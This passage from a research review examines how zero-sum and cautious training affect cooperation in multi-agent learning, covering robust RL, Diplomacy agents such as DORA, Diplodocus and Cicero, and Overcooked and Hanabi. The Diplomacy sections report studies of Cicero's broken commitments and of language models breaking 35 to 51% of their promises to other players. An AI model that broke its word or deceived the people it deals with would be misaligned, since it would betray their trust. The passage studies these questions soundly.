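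According to Shoham and colleagues, the friend rule suits games with an outcome that is best for everyone, and the foe rule suits games with a saddle point. A saddle point is a pair of actions where neither player gains by changing its own action or loses if the other player changes theirs. The stag hunt has both kinds of outcome. Two stag hunters get the highest payoff in the table, and if both players hunt hare, neither gains by switching or loses if the other switches. The payoffs therefore don't determine which rule to use, so the designer has to know something about the partner. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman wrote that it still wasn't clear whether the general-sum problem could be meaningfully solved.

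One partial answer is to be cautious only about long-run results. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) built M-Qubed, a learning algorithm for repeated games that balances caution with optimism and with responding to what the partner does. They proved that it is secure in every general-sum game that fits in a payoff table, and in experiments two copies often learned to cooperate. The stag hunt shows how security and cooperation can be compatible. Over 1,000 rounds, always hunting hare earns 3,000 points. Ten failed attempts at stag lose 30 of those points, or 1%, while a successful attempt can bring an extra point in every later round.

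The designers of minimax-Q and the foe rule built in their caution, so it is little evidence of what zero-sum training does to an agent that learns in the ordinary way. Such an agent may also end up playing maximin in its training game, either because it has learned a general habit of guarding against the worst or because it has learned only which moves work in that game. An agent that had learned the general habit would behave differently in a stag hunt from one that had learned only the moves. Littman's football experiments don't test this difference because his agents played only football.

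### Training against worst-case disturbances and partners

Engineers have also used zero-sum training to make robots more robust, and here the trained agent later performs a task without an opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop, swim or balance a pole while a second agent pushed them. The second agent's reward was the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The two took turns learning, and each one's policy stayed fixed while the other trained.

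Pinto and colleagues then removed the adversary and compared the robots with others that had learned the same tasks undisturbed. On their best runs, the adversarially trained robots scored about 7% higher on one running task and 8% higher on a walking task, about 1% lower on swimming and hopping, and the same on pole balancing. They also performed better when the researchers changed the robots' weight or the floor's friction. This is good evidence that skill learned in a zero-sum game can carry over to a task with no opponent.

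The method works only if the adversary is fairly weak. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can stop the robot from ever succeeding. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), Huang, Xu and colleagues argue that the zero-sum set-up can produce overly conservative agents. They replaced it with a general-sum game in which the adversary looks for conditions that are hard but still solvable. Their agents trained more stably and were more robust in robot control and motorway merging.

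Being too cautious about other agents can do more harm than being too cautious about a slippery floor, because the agents might have cooperated. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, trained each agent as if all the others, including teammates, would act to minimise its reward. Finding the true worst case took too much computation, so they approximated it by shifting each of the other agents' actions a small step in the direction that most reduced the learner's expected reward. In four environments that mixed cooperation and competition, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with the standard method.

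That success came from adding only a little caution. Li and colleagues note that if the step is too large, agents may fail to learn good policies. If the step is small, agents get less protection than the word "worst-case" suggests. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that the method finds only the worst behaviour close to what the other agents already do, and can still fail against opponents with very different strategies. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) similarly reports that agents trained against approximate adversaries, using several other methods, handled those adversaries well but failed against stronger ones. Its proposed alternative, which trains without an adversary, was more robust.

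Cooperative training can break down completely when a full-strength adversary takes the partner's place. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a small game in which both players receive the same reward. The learner picks A or B, and its partner picks C, D or E. C goes well with A, and D with B, but E gives both players −1 whatever the learner does. An adversary in the partner's role always picks E, so the learner scores −1 with either action and has nothing to learn from.

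Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage. They prevent it by requiring the adversary's behaviour to be the best reply to something the learner might do. E is never a best reply, so the adversary must play C or D. The learner's safest plan is then to mix A and B equally, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any sensible partner. The requirement makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because hurting the learner is always a best reply. They used this requirement to train agents that coped better with different partners in several cooperative games.

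The requirement rules out sabotage but allows distrust. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is a best reply to a partner who hunts hare, so the adversary may still hunt hare. A learner preparing for the worst sensible partner therefore still hunts hare.

### Caution that makes agents cooperate

The evidence so far suggests that caution makes agents worse partners, but it can also do the opposite. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, used a milder form of it to improve cooperation with strangers. Their agents imagine that the partner will behave worse than it really does, but not arbitrarily worse. An agent with strategy x and a partner who actually plays y values the situation at

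min over y′ of [ U(x, y′) + (1/τ) KL(y′, y) ].

U is the agent's average payoff, and y′ is the behaviour it fears. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y′ is from the partner's actual behaviour, so far-fetched fears count for less. The number τ sets the degree of caution. When τ is near zero, the agent expects the partner's actual behaviour. As τ grows without limit, the agent approaches maximin play.

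In the stag hunt, an agent following the formula hunts stag when the probability that its partner will do so is above (1 − e^(−3τ)) / (1 − e^(−4τ)). This threshold rises from 0.75 when τ is close to zero to about 0.90 at τ = 0.5 and about 0.97 at τ = 1. Unlike a maximin player, the agent will always hunt stag if its partner is certain to, but its milder caution still makes cooperation harder.

Qu and colleagues got their improvement in games where players are mainly tempted to let someone else do the work. In one of their examples, each player gets 1 if at least one of them does a job, but doing it lowers that player's payoff by 0.4.

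| | Partner works | Partner shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| **Agent shirks** | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

An agent that trains with a hard-working partner learns to shirk and get a payoff of 1. If it is then paired with a shirker from another training run, both get nothing. A cautious agent does the job itself in case its partner stops working. Even a full maximin agent cooperates in this game, because working guarantees 0.6 and shirking guarantees nothing. Working also benefits the partner, unlike the safe action in the stag hunt, which is to go off alone.

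Qu and colleagues prove two general results. In one class of games, where the players' efforts add up towards a common goal, more caution always increases the reward they share. In two-player games with a shared reward and a private cost of effort, enough caution rules out any given amount of free-riding. Both results also assume that players choose somewhat at random, which matters because, under the formula, an agent has no reason to guard against an action its partner never takes.

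More shared reward doesn't always leave the players better off. In another of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without caution, each supplies a third of the force needed, so they fall short. If the force needed is 1 and we ignore random variation, this gives each robot a total penalty of about 0.111. If caution raises each robot's push to 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.100. At 0.5 each, they hit the target exactly, but the extra effort raises the penalty to 0.125.

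Qu and colleagues train larger agents by giving each one an adversary that stands in for its partner. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for deviating from the real partner's current behavior. They compare this method with standard training, in which each agent learns alongside its partner.

In a small kitchen game based on the video game Overcooked, players share a reward for picking up onions and putting them in a pot, but each is penalized for its own movements. Standard training always ended with one agent standing back while the other worked, and scores fell sharply when the experimenters paired agents from separate runs. With the cautious method, both agents worked, and their scores were higher and stayed high when they were paired with agents from other runs. In a game of tag with two chasers, the cautious agents scored slightly lower in training but much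 better with new partners and against a new runner. Cautious agents were also more consistent with new partners in a simplified version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards.

The last experiment was small and used language models. Two models answered a school maths problem, then read each other's reasoning and revised their answers over two more rounds. Qu and colleagues call this a debate, but both models benefit from a right answer, unlike in the competitive safety method also called debate. When models of different sizes worked together for the first time, the cautious method raised the share of problems that both got right from 71% to 85% for one pair, and by about 2 to 4 percentage points for the other five. The trained models also did better when their partner was a small model with no training for the task.

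These results are a real exception to the idea that training against an adversary makes agents uncooperative, because each agent's adversary had exactly the opposite objective. But that adversary had to behave much like a partner who shared the agent's goal. An opponent in an ordinary zero-sum game has no such restriction, so the caution an agent learns there is more likely to resemble the maximin kind.

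Together, the job game and the stag hunt could test for that kind of caution. A maximin player does the job itself and hunts hare, whatever it knows about its partner. A self-interested agent whose partner reliably works and hunts stag would instead shirk the job and hunt stag.

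## Diplomacy agents

Agents for the board game Diplomacy had to learn how to treat other players, whereas minimax-Q's caution was written into its learning rule. A Diplomacy player without allies rarely wins.

### The game and its scoring

Seven players each command a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each power starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and it gains or loses units as it gains or loses centres. Anyone who holds 18 centres wins outright. The number of centres never changes, so once the powers have occupied the neutral ones, each can gain centres only by taking them from another.

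On every turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or help an army across water. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a defender, but an attacker with one supporter can dislodge a defender with none. Players may support each other's units. A support order works only if it matches what the supported unit does, so allies have to agree on who attacks, who supports and where.

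*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as almost essential to victory, even though only one player can win. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't exchange messages and can show their intentions only through their orders, for instance by supporting another player's unit. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding.

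If nobody reaches 18 centres, the game ends in a draw. Researchers usually score draws by the sum-of-squares rule, which divides the square of a player's centre count by the sum of all players' squared counts. In this invented example, five powers survive, and B and C cooperate against A, each taking two of its centres.

| Power | Centres before | Score before | Centres after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
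| **A** | 10 | 40.0% | 6 | 14.4% |
| **B** | 8 | 25.6% | 10 | 40.0% |
| **C** | 6 | 14.4% | 8 | 25.6% |
| **D** | 5 | 10.0% | 5 | 10.0% |
| **E** | 5 | 10.0% | 5 | 10.0% |

The two allies together gain the 25.6 points that A loses. An outright winner gets 100% and the others get nothing. Scores therefore always add up to 100%, which makes Diplomacy a constant-sum game, though players still have plenty of room to form alliances. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

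### DORA, trained from scratch

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that Facebook AI Research trained by self-play, without any human games. The main technical obstacle was the number of possible moves, since a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders. On each turn, one of DORA's networks proposes about 50 combinations for each player, and another estimates the scores that would follow. DORA treats the turn as a small game in which each player chooses among these candidates, computes an approximate Nash equilibrium and plays its own strategy from it. It also tries small changes to the candidates, in case the first network left out a better combination. In training, the first network learns to propose the equilibrium moves, and the second learns to estimate the position's value.

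"No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" first tests DORA on a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, with France against Austria on the same map. Five strong human players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was clearly superhuman, although another agent trained only to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

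For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new DORA from scratch. In each test game, one agent of one kind played against six of another. DORA's opponents were DipNet, which imitates people, and the stronger SearchBot, both of which had learned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA from a different random seed.

| One agent | Six opponents | Average score of the one agent |
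|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The scores are hard to explain by skill alone. If DORA were simply the better player, SearchBot would do badly among six DORAs, but a lone DORA should also do well among six SearchBots, and it scored slightly below average. The last two rows are even harder to explain this way, because both runs used the same method and should be about equally strong, yet each did badly as the outsider.

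Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game's many equilibria. Suppose two neighbours could both gain by attacking a third. Either could lead the attack, and they could strike in several places. Each arrangement works if both players expect it, but a player who supports an attack in one province gets nothing if its ally attacks in another. Agents that have practised only with their own copies settle on one arrangement, and players they haven't trained with don't know it. Such arrangements are conventions, like keeping left on the road, and agents in common-payoff games have the same problem.

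Starting from human play helped, but further self-play reduced some of the benefit. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent whose networks had first learned from human games, and a fixed human-imitation network proposed the moves during its self-play. Between 50,000 and 300,000 training updates, its score fell from 36.3% to 28.4% among six SearchBots and from 45.6% to 35.9% among six DipNets, both of which resembled human players.

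### Keeping self-play close to human play

SearchBot avoids this drift because it doesn't learn by self-play. Gray and colleagues trained a network to imitate players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot takes the moves people are most likely to make and computes an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation network afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Its method for computing equilibria had already succeeded in poker, so a technique from adversarial games also worked in a game of alliances when combined with a model of human play.

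Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) reintroduced self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, is penalized for departing from human play. The penalty is calculated using a network trained on human games, which gives the probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a in the current position. This network stays fixed while Diplodocus trains.

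Each simulated player then tries to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ KL(π, τ).

Here π is the player's policy, u is its expected score, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the player's policy and human play. The number λ sets the price of unusual behaviour. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and Q(a) is the expected score of action a, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

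τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

So an action becomes more likely if people often choose it or if it scores well, and λ determines which matters more. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but A has an expected score of 0.20 and B of 0.25. The formula gives these results:

| λ | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% |

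The player takes the better move nearly every time when λ is low, but when λ is high it behaves like an ordinary person and usually misses that move.

Real opponents vary, so Diplodocus draws a different λ for each simulated player on each round of the calculation. Some simulated players follow human habits closely, while others play for points. For its own move, Diplodocus uses a λ of only 0.0001 after the first turn. With that λ, always making a move that people choose once in a million times lowers its score by about 0.0014 of a win. During play, the penalty therefore restrains its own choices very little and mostly affects its predictions of the other players' moves, and hence which moves it rates highly.

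The agent uses the same calculation throughout self-play, so it also learns what positions are worth among players who act like people. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with different values of λ.

The researchers also trained BRBot against six simulated players that imitated people and did not learn. BRBot's training did not penalize unusual moves. The researchers then entered all three agents and a DORA agent in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that one player was a machine but not which. Each agent played 50 games.

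| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The averages have standard errors of three or four points, so the tournament can't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or than BRBot. The evidence that Diplodocus is better than DORA is stronger, because in separate games among AI agents, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of one point. Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how well the agents' networks predicted human moves. Diplodocus-High kept predicting them well as it trained, while agents without the penalty moved away from human play.

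### Cicero and the question of honesty

In full-press Diplomacy, an agent also has to talk. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent that combines a planner with a language model. The planner uses the penalty method to predict what each power will do, given the board and Cicero's conversations so far, and then chooses Cicero's orders. The language model, trained on human players' messages, receives planned orders for Cicero and the recipient and writes a message that fits those orders. Filters then remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected score.

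Cicero bases each message on the orders it plans to play at that moment, so its messages tend to be honest when it sends them. It can still go back on what it said, because it makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message. The last filter can also block a message that would reveal an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the resulting dialogue as largely honest and helpful.

Cicero's honesty is weak evidence about the effects of constant-sum training, because the designers built it in. Cicero's self-play did not include conversation, which would have taken too much compute to simulate, so Cicero could not have learned from self-play whether lying is advantageous.

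Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league and averaged 25.8% of the total score, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the other six players in each game split the remaining 74.2%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, looked more closely at how Cicero treats people. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and with Cicero playing the remaining powers. Cicero won 20 of them, but it would have won about 14 by chance because it held 99 of the 168 seats. Whichever of the seven powers it played, it also ended with more centres on average than people did with that power.

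The players, who knew they were facing a machine, marked messages they thought were lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues also used a program to detect broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| A person to another person | 1.5% | 7.1% |

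People marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as they marked other people's, although a program for detecting broken commitments found that Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did. Neither measure is reliable. Only five of the messages between people that recipients marked as lies were deliberate lies. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked the program, only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also couldn't detect the betrayal of an alliance that a player had agreed to in general terms. The figures therefore don't show that Cicero is either unusually treacherous or unusually honest.

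Cicero was a less persuasive ally than a person. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another person made the suggestion. Cicero's victories seem to come mainly from tactics. In games among seven Ciceros, the best form of communication added about 0.2 centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's communication is more transactional than the alliance-building of top human players.

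However, the human players also caused some of the distance between themselves and Cicero. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies (273 of roughly 5,150), but only about 2% of their messages to each other (45 of roughly 2,280). An agent disposed to cooperate would also find it hard to build alliances with people who lied to it more than twice as often as they lied to each other.

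### Language models without Diplomacy training

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game from written instructions. They are a useful baseline because any treachery they show can't have come from Diplomacy self-play.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play France against six copies of a small model and used another language model to check whether they kept their promises. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. Models broke 60 to 78% of their promises to support a unit or join an attack, but only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

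Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires exactly the right order. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the check counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

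The prompt also made a large difference. Mistral Small told its units to hold 59% of the time with the original prompt, and 24% of the time after Duffy and colleagues rewrote it to demand attacks and compare the units to conquistadors. Devstral Small won three of ten games as France with the original prompt and nine of ten with the aggressive one. These changes involved no training, so an experiment on what self-play does to a language model would have to use the same prompt before and after self-play.

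As their own territory grew, most models also rated the other powers as more hostile. This is reasonable in Diplomacy, where everyone else has an interest in stopping the leader, but a model that carried the same habit into business negotiations would see people as hostile when they had no reason to oppose it.

Other results suggest that these models can be too accommodating for the game. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), models mostly proposed deals that would benefit both sides, and they adapted poorly when partners betrayed them. OpenAI's o1 ended with far fewer centres when it could negotiate than when it couldn't. Duffy and colleagues found something similar with o3, which beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on their scale when the models couldn't exchange messages, but by only 0.65 when they could. They suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. *SPIN-Bench* attributes o1's weaker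 play to the volume of messages, which could also explain o3's smaller lead.

Human data changed how Diplodocus moved, and it can also change how a model negotiates. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 18,420 messages from turns that left the human player with more centres. The models' messages became more like people's, especially in compliments, apologies and attempts to build rapport. But the models only wrote replies and didn't play full games, so the experiment can't show whether they became better allies in their moves as well as their messages.

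### Was DORA hostile?

Of the Diplomacy agents, DORA seems to show the clearest signs of a hostile disposition. After the tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues gave three Diplomacy experts seven games by each agent, without identifying the agents. One expert wrote that DORA picked fights in places where it shouldn't have been and failed to cooperate with its neighbours. Another complained that it attacked too many players at once and annoyed them. Taken alone, these comments and DORA's self-play training might suggest that the training had made it aggressive.

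This conclusion is flawed because DORA failed at the game it had trained on, with the same map, rules and scoring. Only the other players were new. The superhuman two-player DORA was a separate agent, and nobody tested it in the seven-player game. The seven-player agent's failure is therefore not evidence that anything carried over from a zero-sum game to a general-sum one, or even from the two-player game to the seven-player one.

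Comparing DORA with BRBot better separates the effect of the payoffs from that of the training partners. BRBot also trained on constant-sum Diplomacy and was free to make any move that would raise its score, however ruthless. But it trained with agents that imitated people, and it averaged 23% with real people, compared with DORA's 13%. If rewarding agents for a share of a fixed total were enough to make them bad partners, BRBot should have struggled too. This suggests that DORA's training partners were the problem, although the two agents' training differed in other ways and the gap between their scores is only about two standard errors. The experts weren't impressed by BRBot's cooperation either, but one of them said it tried too hard, signaling friendship to everyone at once.

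One expert's comments on DORA also fit this explanation. The expert wrote that DORA seemed to be trying to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia wouldn't attack, which is the opposite of assuming the worst case.

The experts' impressions are weak evidence. One rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low, another as very strong and the third as good. An unfamiliar style can also look aggressive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected strategies, describes Diplodocus moving into an Austrian home centre early in a game. Players of no-press Diplomacy would often take that as an act of war.

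None of this proves that DORA wasn't hostile to the other players, since equal hostility toward all of them wouldn't change how it plays when the total score is fixed. Researchers also can't use average scores to compare how well a group of DORAs and a group of people cooperate, because the seven players in a game always average 14.3%, whether they form stable alliances or fight constantly.

A grudge against one power would be easier to detect. If the position in the earlier table, before the attack, came on the last turn, power B could do nothing or help C take a centre from D. Helping would lower B's score from 25.6% to 25.2%, because C's share would grow, and would lower D's from 10% to 6.3%. C couldn't return the favour, so B would be giving up 0.4 percentage points to lower D's score by 3.7, as an agent with a grudge against D might. Duffy and colleagues' software can replay a single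 turn many times, which would let researchers check whether an agent makes such choices consistently. They would also have to check that it had predicted the other players' moves correctly, since an agent that expected C to attack someone else might do the same harm by mistake.

Testing for general hostility would require a different game, in which the agent could give up some of its own points to destroy a stranger's, without anyone gaining the destroyed points. DORA can't take that test because its networks only work for Diplomacy, but a language model could. Researchers could train one copy of a model by self-play on ordinary Diplomacy and another on a version where peaceful neighbours both earn extra points, so that the total can grow. They could then test both copies in the new game. If only the copy trained on ordinary Diplomacy gave up points to harm the stranger, and it had not misinterpreted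 the new payoffs, that would be evidence that zero-sum training had made it hostile.

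## Overcooked, Hanabi and play with unfamiliar partners

DORA did badly with players it hadn't trained with, and so do many agents trained without any opponents. The best evidence comes from Overcooked and Hanabi, games in which all players receive the same reward.

### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned the video game Overcooked into a simple test of teamwork. Two cooks share one of five kitchens, each of which poses a different problem. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both cooks 20 points.

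| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| **Coordination Ring** | The cooks have to get round a ring without blocking each other |
| **Forced Coordination** | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| **Counter Circuit** | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round |

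Carroll and colleagues trained one group of agents by self-play. In a second group, three agents trained with one another, and altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst. Neither group met partners from outside its own run during training. To simulate human partners, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen and trained networks to imitate the players. They made two imitators per kitchen from separate halves of the recordings, using one as the training partner for a third group of agents and the other as the partner in the tests.

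The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well with agents like themselves but far worse with the test imitator. They struggled to match even the score that a plain imitator achieved with it. The test imitator's clumsy play explains only part of the drop, because an agent that had trained with it did much better. The agents that had trained with the other imitator came closer to that agent's score.

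Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agents trained with an imitator beat both other kinds in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The differences were smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out what the agents expected and adapted. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, including many in which people ignored the task and got in the agent's way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

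Some of the failures looked like stubbornness. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they moved as if traffic went only one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. These agents had never encountered a partner who came the other way, though someone watching might call them aggressive.

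### Weak opponents and weak partners

Self-play programs have beaten experts at Go, even though people play quite differently from the copies of themselves the programs trained against. Carroll and colleagues explain why unfamiliar play hurts self-play agents so much more in Overcooked. In their example of a zero-sum game, the agent moves first and goes right, expecting the person to reply with the move that holds it to 3 points, but it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In their common-payoff game, the agent goes left, expecting the reply that gives both players 8, but both get 1 if the person makes a mistake.

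The same contrast holds in general. Let x and y be the two players' strategies in a Nash equilibrium, let u be the agent's payoff, and suppose the other player switches from y to some other strategy y′. Then

u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y) in a two-player zero-sum game, and

u(x, y′) ≤ u(x, y) in a common-payoff game.

In the zero-sum game, y is the worst reply for the agent, so the agent can't lose if its opponent switches to another reply. In the common-payoff game, y is the best reply for both players, so a switch can't raise the payoff and could lower it by any amount. If we changed the 1 in the example to −1,000, an agent that was sure of its partner would still go left.

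Training an agent with a copy of itself adds to the problem. Lauffer and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game the copy gains by attacking the agent's weaknesses, so the agent has to fix them, but in a cooperative game the copy avoids those weaknesses because exposing them would lower its own reward too.

Nothing in the Overcooked agents' training rewarded them for another player's loss, so zero-sum training can't explain their failures. This makes them a useful comparison group. If an agent trained on zero-sum games fails with strangers, the failure is evidence about the effect of its training payoffs only if agents like these don't fail in the same way.

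The self-play cook wastes time waiting because it expects its partner to deliver the soup from the top pot. This mistake is also the opposite of worst-case caution, which would make a cook hesitate to rely on its partner for anything.

### Unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues also considered that training with an imitator may help simply because its erratic moves create more varied situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this an unlikely explanation for their results, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of evidence for it in *OvercookedV2*.

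A guessing game illustrates the idea. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and its number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could guess correctly with any Alice. But if he trains with an Alice who always presses the same button, he learns only what the two bulbs that button can light mean, and he fails when a new Alice lights a different one. He fails because he has seen too little of the game, since he and Alice don't need a convention to play it well.

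Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play in which each game started from a situation that had come up when different agents played together.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: other runs | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
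| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. That fits the results in Forced Coordination well. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, however, agents given varied starting situations still lost about a quarter of their score when paired with agents other than copies of themselves, so incompatible habits may still matter there. The experiment's design also made the test easier, because the starting situations came from games among the same agents that later met in the test.

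Ordinary self-play may look safe in the simple kitchens in the table's first two rows only because agents from separate runs of one method happen to learn similar habits. Lauffer and colleagues took a self-play agent that scored 240 with its copy in Cramped Room and trained a partner to find its weaknesses. The partner's behaviour had to be a best reply to some possible cook, so it couldn't simply sabotage the game. The pair scored 4.6. The agent's policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise round each other, but the new partner moved anticlockwise, so each stood waiting for the other to get out of the way.

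### Hanabi

Hanabi depends much more on conventions. The usual deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and players try to build a stack of each colour in order. Every card they place earns a point, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend a hint token to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. A third wrongly played card ends the game with a score of 0.

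Hint tokens are scarce, so skilled partners use a hint to convey more than it literally states. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) explains how self-play turns chance patterns into such meanings. Suppose an agent happens to make a certain move more often when its partner holds a playable card. Its copy learns the pattern and plays the card, and the reward reinforces both behaviours. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for which a "red" or "yellow" hint came to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a new partner could not guess.

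Playing with unfamiliar partners lowers scores more in Hanabi than in Overcooked. According to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), independently trained agents built by Bard and colleagues scored 20 to 22 with themselves and 0 to 5 with one another. In *A Cooperative Benchmark*, Bellemare describes the fall as "from near-perfect to near-zero". The scoring rules exaggerate the fall somewhat, since a pair that has placed 15 cards still gets 0 after its third mistake.

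*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) connects these losses to the payoffs by proving a limit on how much a self-play agent can lose when it meets new players. The limit grows with δ, the game's distance from one made up entirely of constant-sum contests between pairs of players. A two-player constant-sum game has a δ of zero, so a well-trained agent there can lose almost nothing against a new opponent. In a miniature version of Hanabi, δ was 0.5, which put the limit at about 1, and the self-play agents' actual vulnerability was about that large.

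Language models may cope better with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that mixed two models scored between what each model scored when teamed with copies of itself.

### Training for strangers

One remedy, called other-play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Suppose two players win 10 points each if they pick the same one of five identical boxes, or 8 if they both pick a sixth box with a mark on it. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the identical boxes and earn 10 with their own copies. But agents from separate runs match only one time in five, for an average of 2. Other-play shuffles the identical boxes for one of the two copies during training, so picking an identical box averages only 2 in training too, and the agents learn to pick the marked box. They then earn 8 both with their own copies and with agents from other runs.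 In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours. Its weakness, as Gessler and colleagues note, is that the designer has to know in advance which things are interchangeable.

People scored about the same in Hanabi with an other-play agent as with a program that followed hand-written rules, but they clearly preferred the rule-based program. Like the Diplomacy experts' comments, such preferences are poor evidence of an agent's disposition.

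A second remedy, fictitious co-play, gives the agent many training partners. Developers train several self-play agents separately and save copies at different stages, including early ones that play poorly. They then train a new agent to do well with all of them. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained this way, without any human data, got strong results in Overcooked with unfamiliar agents and with people.

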